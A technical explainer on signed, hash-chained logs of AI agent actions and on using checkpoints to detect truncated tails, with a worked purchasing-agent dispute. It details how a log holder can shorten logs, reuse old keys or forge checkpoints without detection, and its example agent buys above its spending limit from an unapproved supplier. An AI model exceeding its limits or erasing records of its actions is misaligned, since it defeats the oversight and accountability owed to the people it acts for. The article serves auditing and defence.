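# Detecting missing tails in AI agent action logs with signed checkpoints

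## Signed logs of agent actions and their checkpoints

A signed action log is a file in which software running alongside an AI agent records each action the agent takes or attempts, such as a payment, a database change or an email. The software signs each entry and adds it to the end of the file. Each entry also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so checking the log reveals an edit in the middle. But if someone removes the newest entries, the shorter log still passes every check, because no remaining entry refers to the missing ones. Detecting the loss requires information from outside the log, usually a checkpoint, which is a separately signed statement of how long the log was and how it ended at one moment.

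People build these logs with disputes in mind. Suppose a service firm runs a purchasing agent for a client, and the client suspects that the agent overspent. The firm holds the only record of what the agent did, and the client has no particular reason to trust the firm. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) calls this a first-party evidence problem, in which the party that ran the agent answers from its own logs. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) points out that ordinary application logs are little help, since the operator who writes them can also change them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a harder case in which one organisation's agent delegates a task to another's, the task causes harm, and the two organisations disagree about who authorised it. A neutral third party then has to check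 the record without trusting either operator.

### Hashes, signatures and action records

A hash function turns any string of bytes into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes, which programmers usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Someone who kept only the hash of a document can therefore recognise the document later and reject an altered copy.

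A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature over some bytes, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits those exact bytes. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed them, but it does not identify that holder, so Sahu requires the checker to learn which key belongs to whom through a channel separate from the log. A valid signature also does not show that the content is true. Toraman claims only that a particular key issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, not that the agent acted wisely or that the payment arrived.

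An action record is a signed entry recording that an agent attempted or took an action. In Sahu's format, it contains an identifier, the kind of action, the details, a success flag, the time, the signer's public key, the signature and, optionally, the names of the agent and the user. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) allows five outcomes, including "denied", so a payment blocked by a policy check also leaves a record. The time in a record comes from the signer's own clock, and both Toraman and Sahu warn against treating it as evidence of when anything happened.

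Toraman and Sahu call an action record a "receipt", but the published standard for transparency services uses that word for a service's signed proof that it has logged a statement. This section calls the first an "action record" and the second a "registration receipt".

### From single records to a chain

Signatures on separate records would not stop anyone from dropping one out of the middle. The designs deal with this by linking the records into a hash chain, a sequence in which each record carries a hash of its predecessor. In Sharif's version, record $N$ carries the value

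$$h_{N-1} = \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{JCS}(r_{N-1}))$$

where $r_{N-1}$ is the complete previous record, including its signature if it has one. JCS is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a rule for writing a JSON object as one fixed sequence of bytes. Some rule of this kind is necessary because JSON, the text format of the records, allows the same content in different orders and with different spacing, and each variant would have its own hash. The first record has no predecessor and carries a null value instead.

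The verifier checks the chain by hashing each record in order, starting with the first, and comparing the result with the hash stored in the next record. If someone has edited record 5, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 6. Correcting that copy changes record 6, which breaks the link to record 7, and so on up to the last record. Every corrected record would also need a new signature.

An outsider without the private key cannot produce those signatures. Sahu acknowledges that whoever holds the key can re-sign an edited history from any point forward, and nothing in the format reveals the change. This matters when the operator is under suspicion, because the operator usually controls the key. The chain alone cannot hold the signer to an earlier version of the log. That requires a statement that someone else has kept.

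The designs all link records in a hash chain, but they hash different bytes. Sharif hashes the whole previous record after canonicalization. Toraman leaves the signature value and the record's own hash field out of the hash. Sahu hashes the previous line of the file exactly as written, so checking the links doesn't require canonicalization. Toraman also requires a verifier to reject a record that contains an unfamiliar field, while Sahu requires it to ignore the field. Because of these differences, a program written for one format will not check a log in another.

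The last record of a log is its head, which a verifier identifies by sequence number and hash. The most recent records, up to and including the head, form the tail. Truncation is the removal of a contiguous run of records from the end of the log. The head's hash covers the hash of the record before it, which covers the one before that, and so on back to the first record. A change to the linked content of any earlier record therefore changes the head's hash, so a single 32-byte value can identify the whole log.

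A Merkle tree gives a similar summary. Its leaves are the hashes of individual records. Software hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. Changing any leaf changes the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues build one tree for each batch of records, chain its root to that of the previous batch, and post the resulting 32-byte value on a public blockchain. With 100 records per batch, posting cost them $2.30 per 100,000 records. On synthetic workloads, the full system added about 48 microseconds (median) and 512 bytes per record, so price and overhead probably aren't what keep operators from doing this.

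A checkpoint is a signed statement, separate from the records, of a log's length and head (or Merkle root) at one moment. Toraman specifies one that names the chain and gives the head's number and hash. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed mandates on agents, checkpoints are Merkle roots over batches of records, each with a seal and a timestamp. Sahu's format has no checkpoint. It has to work without a network connection, so its basic check uses only the records and a trusted key. Sahu leaves a signed statement of the head to a future revision and tells anyone who needs to detect truncation in the meantime to supply such an anchor.

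### Who signs, who hands over and who checks

Four roles matter in a dispute:

- The issuer signs the action records.
- The presenter hands the log to whoever will check it.
- The verifier is the party, or its software, that does the checking.
- The relying party acts on the result.

In the purchasing dispute, the service firm is both issuer and presenter. The verifier is an auditor's software, and the relying party is the client, who has to decide whether to demand money back.

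The issuer and presenter are often the same party. Sahu expects the signer to be the enforcement point, the component beside the agent that applies the operator's policy. That component normally runs on the operator's machines and writes to the operator's storage, so the operator has the records when someone asks about them months later. The roles can be separated, for example when a platform vendor signs the records and its customer presents them, but this takes deliberate arrangement.

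Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, accept that combining roles makes a system simpler to deploy, but warn that it makes collusion possible between the recorder and the party being recorded. In their view, an agent that records itself can produce useful telemetry, but it cannot by itself give a third party non-repudiation, meaning evidence that the signer cannot later disown. As remedies, they suggest either an independent recorder or registration with a transparency service, a third party that adds signed statements to its own append-only log.

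The same concern applies to the checkpoint, which, as Toraman observes, often comes from the party whose log is in question. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works through an ordinary example. A firm's document agent sends emails, and the firm supplies a signed, hash-chained agent log, but no party outside the firm holds a checkpoint for it. The next steps listed in the paper include anchoring the log with a checkpoint held by another party.

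### A purchasing agent's log

One of Kuehlewind and Birkholz's use cases is a procurement agent that manages orders and stock over days or weeks while its permissions change. The service firm's agent is a small, invented example of a similar agent. Its log has twelve records, numbered 0 to 11.

| Records | What the agent did | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opened the task under the client's spending limit | |
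| 1–4 | Requested and read quotes from two approved suppliers | |
| 5–7 | Ordered 40 monitors, paid for them and filed the confirmation | A, signed when record 7 was the head |
| 8–11 | Found a supplier outside the approved list, ordered 60 more monitors, paid above the limit and filed the confirmation | B, signed when record 11 was the head |

Checkpoint A gives the head as record 7 with hash $h_7$, and checkpoint B gives it as record 11 with hash $h_{11}$. Numbering starts at zero, so A covers eight records and B covers twelve. A is still correct after the later purchase because it describes the log as it was when A was signed.

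The firm might prefer to omit records 8 to 11. If it hands over only records 0 to 7, the auditor sees what looks like a complete log of one purchase within the limit. Whether the auditor can detect the omission depends on which checkpoint, if any, the auditor holds and can trust.

### Drafts, one published standard and a legal duty

Most of the formats described so far are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lasts at most six months unless its author renews it, and the IETF asks readers to cite drafts only as work in progress. Individuals wrote all of these in 2026. Sahu lists seven other drafts with overlapping designs and concedes that chaining the records, signing them and checking them offline are not new ideas. The IETF's tracker lists Toraman's draft as an individual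 document with no RFC stream, so no part of the organisation has adopted it for publication. The August versions by Toraman and Sahu expire in mid-February 2027, and Sharif's March version expired on 29 September 2026. Zhao and colleagues note that even a "MUST" in such a document binds only those who choose to implement it and creates no legal duty.

The effort appears to be getting more organised. Kuehlewind and Birkholz revised their architecture in September 2026, and the proponents of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* asked the IETF for a session on agent auditing to discuss a draft charter.

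Transparency services are further along in standardization. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF published in June 2026 as RFC 9943, describes how such a service registers signed statements and returns a signed proof. It is a standards-track document with IETF consensus. Its worked examples come from software supply chains, and it defines no format for agent records, but the architecture applies to other kinds of statement. Several agent drafts build on it, including Hood's *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (2026), which combines it with Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates.

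*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, for purposes that include identifying situations of risk and monitoring the system in operation. The article does not mention hash chains, signatures or checkpoints, and Zhao and colleagues add that it leaves open which records would settle a given claim about an agent. Its second paragraph does not require conformity with recognised standards, although Sharif reads it that way.

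Sharif's date for the duty, August 2026, is also out of date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duty. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Buying monitors is not among the uses in Annex III, so if the service firm owes its client a log at all, it probably does so under their contract and not under Article 12.

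## Why a shortened log still verifies

The purchasing agent's complete log is the sequence $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_{n-1}$, with $n = 12$. A truncated copy is the sequence $r_0, \dots, r_{m-1}$ for some $m < n$. Its records are byte for byte what the signer wrote, in the original order, and only the last $n - m$ are missing. If the service firm deletes records 9, 10 and 11, the auditor receives records 0 to 8. In record 8, the agent finds a supplier outside the approved list, so the copy reads as if the agent looked at that supplier and bought nothing.

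Truncation is easy to confuse with other faults in a log, most of which the chain does expose:

| Fault | Example in the purchasing log | What a check of the chain shows |
|---|---|---|
| Edited record | Someone lowers the amount in record 6 | The signature on record 6 fails, and record 7 holds a hash that no longer matches |
| Gap in the middle | Someone deletes record 6 | Record 7 follows record 5 but holds the hash of record 6 |
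| Reordered records | Someone swaps records 5 and 6 | The links fail around the swap, and the numbers are out of order |
| Truncation | Someone deletes records 9 to 11 | Nothing |
| Unrecorded action | The agent pays a supplier and nobody writes a record | Nothing |

The results for edits, gaps and reordering assume that whoever changed the file lacked the signing key. Truncation requires no key, so anyone who can delete lines from the file can do it, including a storage administrator or a customer presenting a log that a platform vendor signed. An action that was never recorded is a different problem. As Zhao and colleagues point out, it leaves both the signed entries and any checkpoint of them unchanged.

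Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, eight spread through the interior and two at the end. With only the hash chain, their verifier caught edits and deletions at every position except the final event. It caught them at the second-to-last event because the final event still held that event's hash. If each event also has its own signature, editing the final event breaks its signature (unless the editor has the key), but deleting the event removes the signature too, so there is nothing left to check.

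### Every check looks backwards

Sahu's verifier checks an agent log line by line. It compares hashes and confirms that each line has the required fields, a valid signature and the expected public key, and that the first line has no stored hash. Records in the purchasing log are also numbered, so the auditor's software checks that each number is one higher than the last.

Records 0 to 8 pass all of this. Record 0 has no stored hash, each of the next eight holds the correct hash of its predecessor, the numbers run from 0 to 8 without a gap, and all nine signatures are valid. The same happens wherever the firm cuts:

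1. The checks on record $i$ use only that record, the record before it and the trusted public key. Call them $C_i$. For record 0, they use only the record and the key.
2. The verifier accepts a log of $n$ records when $C_0, C_1, \dots, C_{n-1}$ all hold.
3. For a copy cut to $m$ records, the verifier evaluates only $C_0, \dots, C_{m-1}$. The records are the same, so these checks have the same inputs as before and give the same results.
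4. They all held for the complete log, so they all hold for the copy.

Every prefix of a valid chain is therefore a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents that work on genomes, notes this about its own audit log. The prefix must start at record 0. A log that began at record 4 would fail verification immediately, because its first record would hold the hash of a missing predecessor.

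A cleverer check of the same records would not detect the missing tail. If the agent really had stopped after record 8, an honest firm would have handed over the same nine records, so a program that sees only the records and the key can't reject the truncated log without also rejecting the honest one. Hartung's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, makes the same point in terms of time. The short log was once the complete log, and the verifier should have accepted it then. The verifier can't reject that log later without some further trusted input, such as the current time or the number of records written so far.

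For agent logs, the input needed to detect a missing tail is usually a checkpoint. *BioFirewall* accepts a head hash and a record count stored elsewhere. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), which protects the stored state of autonomous agents, takes a checkpoint at every iteration of the agent's loop. Its guarantee does not cover anything written after the latest checkpoint.

A log's content can still suggest that records are missing. If the firm had deleted only records 10 and 11, the log would end with an order and no payment, and a careful auditor would ask why. But the agent might have crashed, or the payment might not have been due yet. A closing record, which marks the log as finished, is better evidence. It helps only if the verifier knows the log should already have one and if whoever cut the log cannot sign a new one. An agent that runs for weeks may well still have an open log when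 the dispute starts.

### The attack in earlier secure logs

The designers of the first cryptographic logs mostly worried about an intruder who breaks into a machine, finds the keys on it and then removes the evidence from the log. An ordinary signature is useless against this intruder, who can sign the altered log with those keys.

Bellare and Yee brought the problem to wider attention in 1997, as Hartung recounts, and proposed what cryptographers now call forward security. The machine computes each new key from the previous one with a one-way function, then erases the previous one. An intruder who steals the current key cannot recover earlier keys, and so cannot forge earlier entries. Bellare and Yee used message authentication codes (MACs), which resemble signatures except that the same secret key both makes and checks them. They also numbered the entries and ended each period with an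 entry stating how many it contained. This exposes a deletion within a period, but an intruder can still delete the last few periods whole, including their counts, without being detected.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined evolving keys with a hash chain in 1998, and *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) is the journal version. In their setting, an untrusted machine keeps the log and occasionally contacts a trusted machine that knows the first key. One of their examples is an electronic wallet that a bank inspects from time to time. Entry $j$ contains a chain value $Y_j$ and a MAC $Z_j$:

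$$Y_j = H(Y_{j-1}, E(D_j), W_j), \qquad Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $E(D_j)$ is the encrypted content of the entry, $W_j$ is the entry's type, and $A_j$ is the current key. The machine erases $A_j$ once it has computed the next key.

Schneier and Kelsey knew that an intruder could delete a block of entries, but they expected the trusted machine to notice the next time the logging machine contacted it. Ma and Tsudik disagreed in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008). They described a "truncation attack", in which the intruder deletes entries from the end of the log, most obviously those from just before the break-in. They argued that the trusted machine can detect this only if it knows how many entries the log should contain. That would require either a permanent connection or entries written at a fixed rate, and most systems write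 an entry only when something happens.

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine writes a final entry and deletes the key when it closes a log. An intruder who then shortens the log can't produce a valid final entry at an earlier position, because the key for that position is gone. The trusted machine can therefore detect the truncation. A log that is still open has no final entry yet, so the absence of one doesn't show that the log was truncated.

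*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used public-key signatures to separate writing a log from verifying it, so a verifier no longer needed the secret. The scheme still could not reveal whether entries had been deleted from the end of the log. Ma and Tsudik compared the schemes of Bellare and Yee, Schneier and Kelsey, and Holt, found all of them open to this truncation, and were surprised that nobody had dealt with it.

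### One running signature for the whole log

Ma and Tsudik's remedy has the unwieldy name of forward-secure sequential aggregate authentication. "Aggregate" means that the machine folds the signatures or MACs of all the entries into one short value. The MAC version is the easier one to follow. With the records numbered from zero, the machine starts with a key $A_0$, and when it writes record $r_i$ it computes

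$$\mu_i = H(\mu_{i-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{mac}_{A_i}(r_i)), \qquad A_{i+1} = F(A_i)$$

where $\|$ joins two strings and $F$ is another one-way function. (The first tag, $\mu_0$, is just the MAC of record 0.) The machine then erases the old key, the record's own MAC and the previous tag. At any moment it holds one tag, which covers the whole log so far, and one key, which is good only for the next record. A verifier who has obtained $A_0$ from the trusted machine can recompute all the keys and the final tag.

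Suppose the purchasing log worked this way and an intruder broke in after record 11. The intruder finds the twelve records, the tag $\mu_{11}$ and the key $A_{12}$. To pass off records 0 to 8 as the complete log, they need $\mu_8$, which no longer exists. Computing it from the beginning requires the keys $A_0$ to $A_8$, which the machine has erased, and computing it backwards from $\mu_{11}$ requires inverting the hash function. The prefix argument doesn't apply because the verifier now checks one value for the whole log instead of checking records one at a time.

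An intruder might also delete the entire log and claim it never existed. Ma and Tsudik prevent this by having the logging machine register each new log with the trusted machine before writing to it.

The MAC version has the drawback that a verifier who knows the first key can forge a log and fool other verifiers, although not the trusted machine, which checks a separate tag. Ma and Tsudik therefore also offer a version with public-key signatures, which anyone can check. In one variant, the running signature is simply the product of the individual signatures,

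$$\sigma = \sigma_0 \cdot \sigma_1 \cdots \sigma_{11}$$

and extracting the product of the first nine from $\sigma$ alone is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible. But someone who still has $\sigma_9$, $\sigma_{10}$ and $\sigma_{11}$ can divide them out. The machine has to erase the individual signatures for the scheme to work.

The agent log formats of Sahu and Toraman keep a signature in every record so that a verifier can check one record without the others. If the running signature were just the product of those signatures, anyone could multiply the ones for records 0 to 8 and get a valid running signature for a log that ends at record 8. In the full version of their paper, Ma and Tsudik investigate "immutable" aggregates, which are meant to let individual signatures stay in the file. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *BAF and FI-BAF*, take a more direct approach, computing two independent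 sets of signatures, one that the machine keeps record by record and one that it aggregates.

Ma and Tsudik's three signature variants were slow on the hardware of the time. On a 1.73 GHz laptop, they took between 5.6 and 30 milliseconds per entry, and checking a log of 10,000 entries took between 21 seconds and five and a half minutes.

### A late intruder and a dishonest operator

These schemes all depend on the machine behaving properly at the start. Ma and Tsudik assume that it does so until an attacker takes control of it, as do Yavuz and colleagues.

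The protection works against an intruder who arrives late, but it covers only what the machine wrote before the break-in, since the intruder decides what goes into the log afterwards. It is also weaker if the machine changes its key once per period instead of once per record. Hartung explains that the intruder can then recompute every signature made with the current key and cut the log back to the last key change. An employee of the service firm who gained access only after the second purchase and wanted to hide it from their employer would face these restrictions.

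A firm that controls its own logging machine can shorten the log and still make it verify. In Ma and Tsudik's public-key scheme, the machine generates its own first secret key and registers only the public half with an outside authority. The firm can copy the first key before the machine erases it, then use it to compute all the later keys and a valid running signature for a log of any length.

The firm doesn't need the first key to pass off a shortened log. An ordinary backup made after record 7 contains records 0 to 7, the running tag $\mu_7$ and the key $A_8$. Months later the firm can restore the backup and hand over the shorter log. The auditor's software will accept it, because an honest firm would have handed over the same log on the day of the backup. Hartung calls this a reset attack. With $A_8$ the firm could also write a new, more favorable record 8 and continue the log from there.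 The auditor cannot tell from the log whether the firm erased its old keys.

Schneier and Kelsey list, among the uses of their scheme, a computer whose controller wants to "rewrite history". The scheme protects such a computer's log only if something keeps the controller away from the keys, such as the tamper-resistant casing of their electronic wallet. A firm running an agent on its own servers can access the keys, so forward-secure signatures can protect its log from outsiders but not from the firm itself.

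### Proofs and broken schemes

Ma and Tsudik argued only informally that their schemes resist truncation. Yavuz and colleagues defined truncation resistance precisely, as a game. The attacker requests signatures on batches of entries, then steals the current key, and wins by producing a log that verifies but is not made up entirely of whole batches it requested. They prove that winning against their scheme, BAF, would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible on ordinary computers. Signing an entry in BAF takes only a few hash operations. Hartung later described his own schemes as the first with formally proven truncation security, although the BAF proof was already in print.

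Hartung also broke several earlier schemes. In two of the aggregate signature variants that Ma and Tsudik had tested, an attacker can recover a secret key from consecutive signatures. In LogFAS, a scheme by Yavuz and others, anyone with the public key and one valid signature can forge a completely different log of the same length. All three had passed peer review and came with security proofs. The two broken Ma and Tsudik variants were the fast ones. Hartung writes that the slow one, based on multiplying signatures, is provably secure under a standard assumption, so *Accountability of Things* (2023) goes too far when it concludes that their aggregate approach is insecure.

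His own method doesn't rely on aggregation. Whenever the machine changes its key, it adds a marker to the log and signs the marker with the outgoing key. At verification, the machine must also show that it holds a key matching the number of markers, for example by signing a random number that the verifier has just chosen. An intruder who breaks in during period 9 and cuts the log back to period 3 would need a key from period 3 or 4. The machine has erased both, but an operator who kept a copy of either one would pass.

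Some schemes still use a single running tag. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) combines the MACs of all entries with XOR, a bitwise operation that is its own inverse. Its security definition gives the attacker only the combined tag because, as with products of signatures, an attacker who also had the individual tags could easily cancel out the last few.

### Log sealing in Linux

Most Linux distributions install journald, the logging service of the systemd software suite, and since 2012 it has offered a forward-secure mode called log sealing. By default the machine computes a MAC, or seal, over the new entries every 15 minutes, then moves to the next key and erases the old one. The administrator keeps a verification key on another machine. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* (2025), found three flaws, all of them present from the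 start:

- The verification tool did not check whether old entries carried a seal made with a newer key. An intruder could therefore invent entries for any past time and seal them with the current key.
- A period without entries produced no seal, which allowed truncation.
- The tool did not fully check the indexes that journald uses to filter entries, so an intruder could hide entries from anyone who viewed the log through a filter.

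Suppose a machine seals its log entries for 8:00 to 8:15 and for 8:15 to 8:30. An intruder who breaks in at 8:35 can exploit the truncation flaw by deleting the entries from the later period along with their seal, then letting logging resume with the current key. The verification tool finds no seal for 8:15 to 8:30, but it reports no problem because a period with no entries would also have no seal.

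Dörre and Ottenhues proposed that journald seal every period, even an empty one, and that the verification tool accept only an unbroken series of seals. They proved that a scheme with this change and a fix for the forgery of old entries protects everything logged in periods that ended before the break-in. They reported the flaws in January 2023, and the systemd developers stopped replying in March. After the researchers submitted the changes themselves, the developers merged fixes for the forgery and truncation flaws into systemd 255, released in December 2023. The official vulnerability entries were still marked "disputed" when the paper came out.

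Journald adopted a weaker truncation fix than the one recommended. It still writes an extra seal when it stops, without changing the key. If journald stopped during the last completed period before the break-in, an intruder can delete the entries that followed the stop and resume logging unnoticed. The fix is still a great improvement because arbitrary truncation can now be detected.

Journald's periods follow the clock, and the verification tool reports the time span it could confirm. An administrator who knows the current time can therefore see when a log stops too early. The current time is the kind of trusted outside input Hartung had in mind. But anyone with the verification key can compute the sealing key for any period. If the service firm set up sealing on its own server, it could have kept a copy of the verification key. It could then delete the second purchase and fill the gap with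 valid seals for empty periods.

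## Which checkpoints a verifier can rely on

Anyone can write a file that looks like a checkpoint, so before the auditor's software compares one with the purchasing log, it has to check that the file is well formed, describes this log and was signed by someone with authority over the log. Toraman's August 2026 draft specifies both the file and these checks.

### The fields and the signature

In Toraman's format, a checkpoint is a small JSON object with six fields. Checkpoint B from the purchasing log might contain the following, with an invented log name, date and key identifier:

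| Field | Value in checkpoint B | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `spec` | `noa.checkpoint/0.1` | Name and version of the format |
| `chain` | `purchasing-17` | Name of the log, which every record in it also carries |
| `highestSeq` | `11` | Sequence number of the head |
| `headHash` | `sha256:` and then $h_{11}$ as 64 hexadecimal digits | Hash of the head |
| `ts` | `2026-06-12T16:40:00Z` | Time of signing, according to the signer |
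| `sig` | `ed25519`, `buyer-1` and the signature itself | Signature algorithm, key identifier and signature value |

To sign the checkpoint $c$, the issuer's software removes the signature value but leaves the algorithm and the key identifier in place. It writes the remaining object $c'$ in canonical form, hashes it and puts a fixed label in front of the hash:

$$m = \texttt{NOA-Checkpoint-v0.1-sig:} \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{JCS}(c'))$$

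The label takes 24 bytes, including the colon, and the hash takes 32. The software signs these 56 bytes with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme.

The label is a domain tag, which ties a signature to one kind of object. Action records have a different tag, `NOA-Receipt-v0.1-sig:`, and the same key may well sign both. The tags prevent anyone from passing off a record's signature as a checkpoint's, or the reverse. A careful verifier would probably notice the swap anyway, because the two objects have different fields, but the tags make the signature check fail even in software that doesn't check the fields.

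### Four checks before the comparison

The verifier first checks the checkpoint's structure. The object must have exactly the six fields, and `sig` must have exactly its three parts. The sequence number must be a non-negative integer, the hash must have 64 lowercase hexadecimal digits, and the time must be valid, so a date in month 13 fails even if its punctuation is right. The signature covers everything except its own value, so if someone adds a seventh field before signing, the signature is still valid and only the rule against extra fields catches the addition.

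The verifier then compares the checkpoint's log name with the name in the records, because the service firm might keep a separate log for another client, and a checkpoint of that log is no evidence about this one. A matching name doesn't prove much, because no registry keeps the names unique. Two firms could both have a log called `purchasing-17`, and the checkpoint has no separate field for the issuer or the client, so the verifier has to rely on the key to tell the two logs apart.

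The signature check requires a keyring, which is a set of public keys that the verifier trusts, each listed under a key identifier. The verifier gets the keyring from a source other than the log and uses it for both records and checkpoints. If the keyring is empty or lacks the signer's key, the verifier cannot authenticate the checkpoint. Toraman says it must then stop without comparing the heads.

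Finally, if the verifier has a list of the keys each agent may use, it checks that the signer's key is listed for the agent that opened the log.

### A bad checkpoint is not evidence against the log

A checkpoint that fails any of these checks is unusable. The verifier reports what was wrong with it and, just as if it had no checkpoint, reaches no conclusion about whether the tail is missing. The log is still valid if its records pass their own checks.

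Suppose the firm's log is accurate and complete, but the client wants to avoid paying. The client generates a new key pair, writes a checkpoint that gives record 14 as the head, signs it and sends it to the auditor. If the auditor's software compared the heads without authenticating the checkpoint, it would conclude that records 12 to 14 were missing. Anyone who could send the auditor a file could make someone else's complete log look incomplete in this way.

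Toraman's own verifiers, written in TypeScript, Python, Go, Rust and C#, made this mistake. When Toraman gave them a complete, unaltered log with a checkpoint signed by an attacker, but no keyring, all five reported tampering. The TypeScript verifier's message was "tail truncated/extended". All five also reported tampering when they had a keyring and the checkpoint failed authentication.

A file of trusted keys can cause the same kind of false report of tampering. Toraman gave all five verifiers an honest log of two records and the correct key in a plain keyring, and they all accepted the log. When Toraman supplied the same key in a newer file format that can also mark keys as retired, the TypeScript verifier still accepted the log, but the other four did not support the format, failed to find the key and reported tampering.

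Testing the verifiers against each other did not expose these faults. In a run of 99 checks on 14 August 2026, the Python verifier agreed with the TypeScript one on every test case. But the Python verifier was written against the TypeScript one, and the Go, Rust and C# versions are ports of the Python one, so verifiers that share an error would still agree. None of the test files used the newer key format.

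The draft's general rule is "A finding names the object that failed, and no other." If the verifier can't authenticate a checkpoint or read a file of keys, the finding names that checkpoint or file. If a record's own signature fails, the verifier should report that record as tampered with.

Under this rule, a dishonest presenter gains no more from handing over a deliberately broken checkpoint than from handing over none, because either way the auditor can't tell whether the tail is missing. However, the client may see "valid" in the report and overlook that the tail is still in question. A verifier that shows the validity result and the tail result side by side would make that less likely.

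### Whose key signed the checkpoint

A valid signature from a trusted key is not enough for a verifier to rely on a checkpoint, because an auditor's keyring may contain many keys, and most of them may have nothing to do with the purchasing agent.

Suppose the keyring also contains the key of an invoicing agent, which a contractor runs for the firm. The contractor has access to the firm's storage and wants to hide the second purchase. They delete records 8 to 11, write a checkpoint that gives record 7 and $h_7$ as the head, and sign it with the invoicing agent's key. The remaining records are genuine, the checkpoint's signature is valid, the keyring includes the key, and the two heads match, so the auditor's software reports that the tail check succeeded. The contractor did not need the purchasing agent's key, because the software accepts a checkpoint signed with any key in the keyring.

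Toraman's remedy is an identity manifest, which lists the key identifiers each agent may use. The verifier reads the agent's name from record 0, looks it up in the manifest and checks that the checkpoint's key is listed for that agent. If the key belongs to another agent, the verifier reports the checkpoint as `UNTRUSTED`. This result is separate from tampering because the checkpoint is intact and its signature is valid, but the signer had no authority over this log.

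In the first version of the draft, from June 2026, Toraman incorrectly wrote that a checkpoint's authority was tied to the key that opened the log, so a verifier would reject an outsider's checkpoint. The August version corrects this. The protection exists only if the verifier has a manifest, and it applies to the set of keys listed for the opening agent, which may include more than one. Anyone who built a verifier from the June text may wrongly believe that it stops the contractor.

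The manifest is optional. A verifier without one may still compare the heads, but it must warn that the checkpoint's signing key is trusted but may not have authority over the log. It must not present the result as an unqualified check for truncation. In Toraman's review of the five verifiers, only the TypeScript one warned that it could not determine which agent a key belonged to.

The draft does not define the manifest's format or say how to distribute, sign, update or revoke it, so the auditor needs some other reason to trust the manifest. The lookup also uses key identifiers rather than the keys themselves, so if an attacker files a second key under `buyer-1` in the auditor's keyring, the manifest will not reveal the substitution.

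More seriously, a manifest doesn't stop the firm itself from deleting records. The firm controls the purchasing agent's key, which belongs on the list, so it can delete records 8 to 11, sign a new checkpoint for record 7 and pass all four checks. The manifest protects the log only from other key holders, so a verifier who wants protection from the firm needs a checkpoint that the firm signed earlier and can no longer withdraw.

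### Several agents in one log

The manifest check looks up only the agent that opened the log. This works when one agent writes all the records, but the draft allows several agents to share a log.

Suppose a separate sourcing agent made the second purchase and signed records 8 to 11 with its own key. Whoever holds the purchasing agent's key can remove those four records and sign a checkpoint for record 7, and the verifier will accept it. The sourcing agent's operator has the best reason to protect the records, but can't do so with its own checkpoint. If it signs one for record 11 to prove that the records existed, the verifier rejects it as `UNTRUSTED` because the key is not listed for the agent that opened the log.

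Toraman acknowledges that a checkpoint from the opening agent does not certify another agent's tail, and requires the verifier to state whose view the check covers. The TypeScript, Python and C# verifiers do this in a warning, but the Go and Rust verifiers can't because their results have no place for warnings.

The manifest also does not restrict which agents may write to a log. Someone with any trusted key can add records at the end under a new agent name, and the records will pass the checks if their links and sequence numbers are correct. A manifest at least prevents that person from certifying the longer log, because the verifier rejects their checkpoint. Giving each agent its own log seems safer when the records may end up in a dispute.

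### Checkpoint age

The signer chooses the time in the `ts` field, as in an action record. The draft defines no expiry date for a checkpoint, so checkpoint A will pass the same checks in ten years as on the day the firm signed it, provided that the auditor still trusts the key. Toraman leaves it to anyone who needs a recent checkpoint to set a maximum age by their own clock and to state that limit in the result.

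An age limit stops people without the signing key from reusing old checkpoints, but it does not stop a signer who is willing to lie about the date. Suppose checkpoint A is dated 3 June, and in September the auditor accepts nothing older than 30 days. Someone without the key cannot pass A off as recent, because changing its date would break the signature. But the firm could have put a September date on A when it signed it in June, or it could sign a new checkpoint for record 7 in September.

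The auditor's own records help more. If the auditor received A directly on 3 June and wrote down the date, they know that A existed by then, whatever its `ts` field contains. If they first receive it from the firm in September, they know only that it existed by September. A fresh random number from the verifier, as in Hartung's scheme, would prove that the signature is recent, though not that the head is current. Toraman's checkpoint has no field for such a number and does not allow extra fields.

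The auditor should keep old checkpoints. If the firm presented a log that ended at record 5, checkpoint A would still conflict with it about record 7, however old the checkpoint was. An old checkpoint provides little evidence about recent records, so an age limit should affect only the auditor's conclusions about those records.

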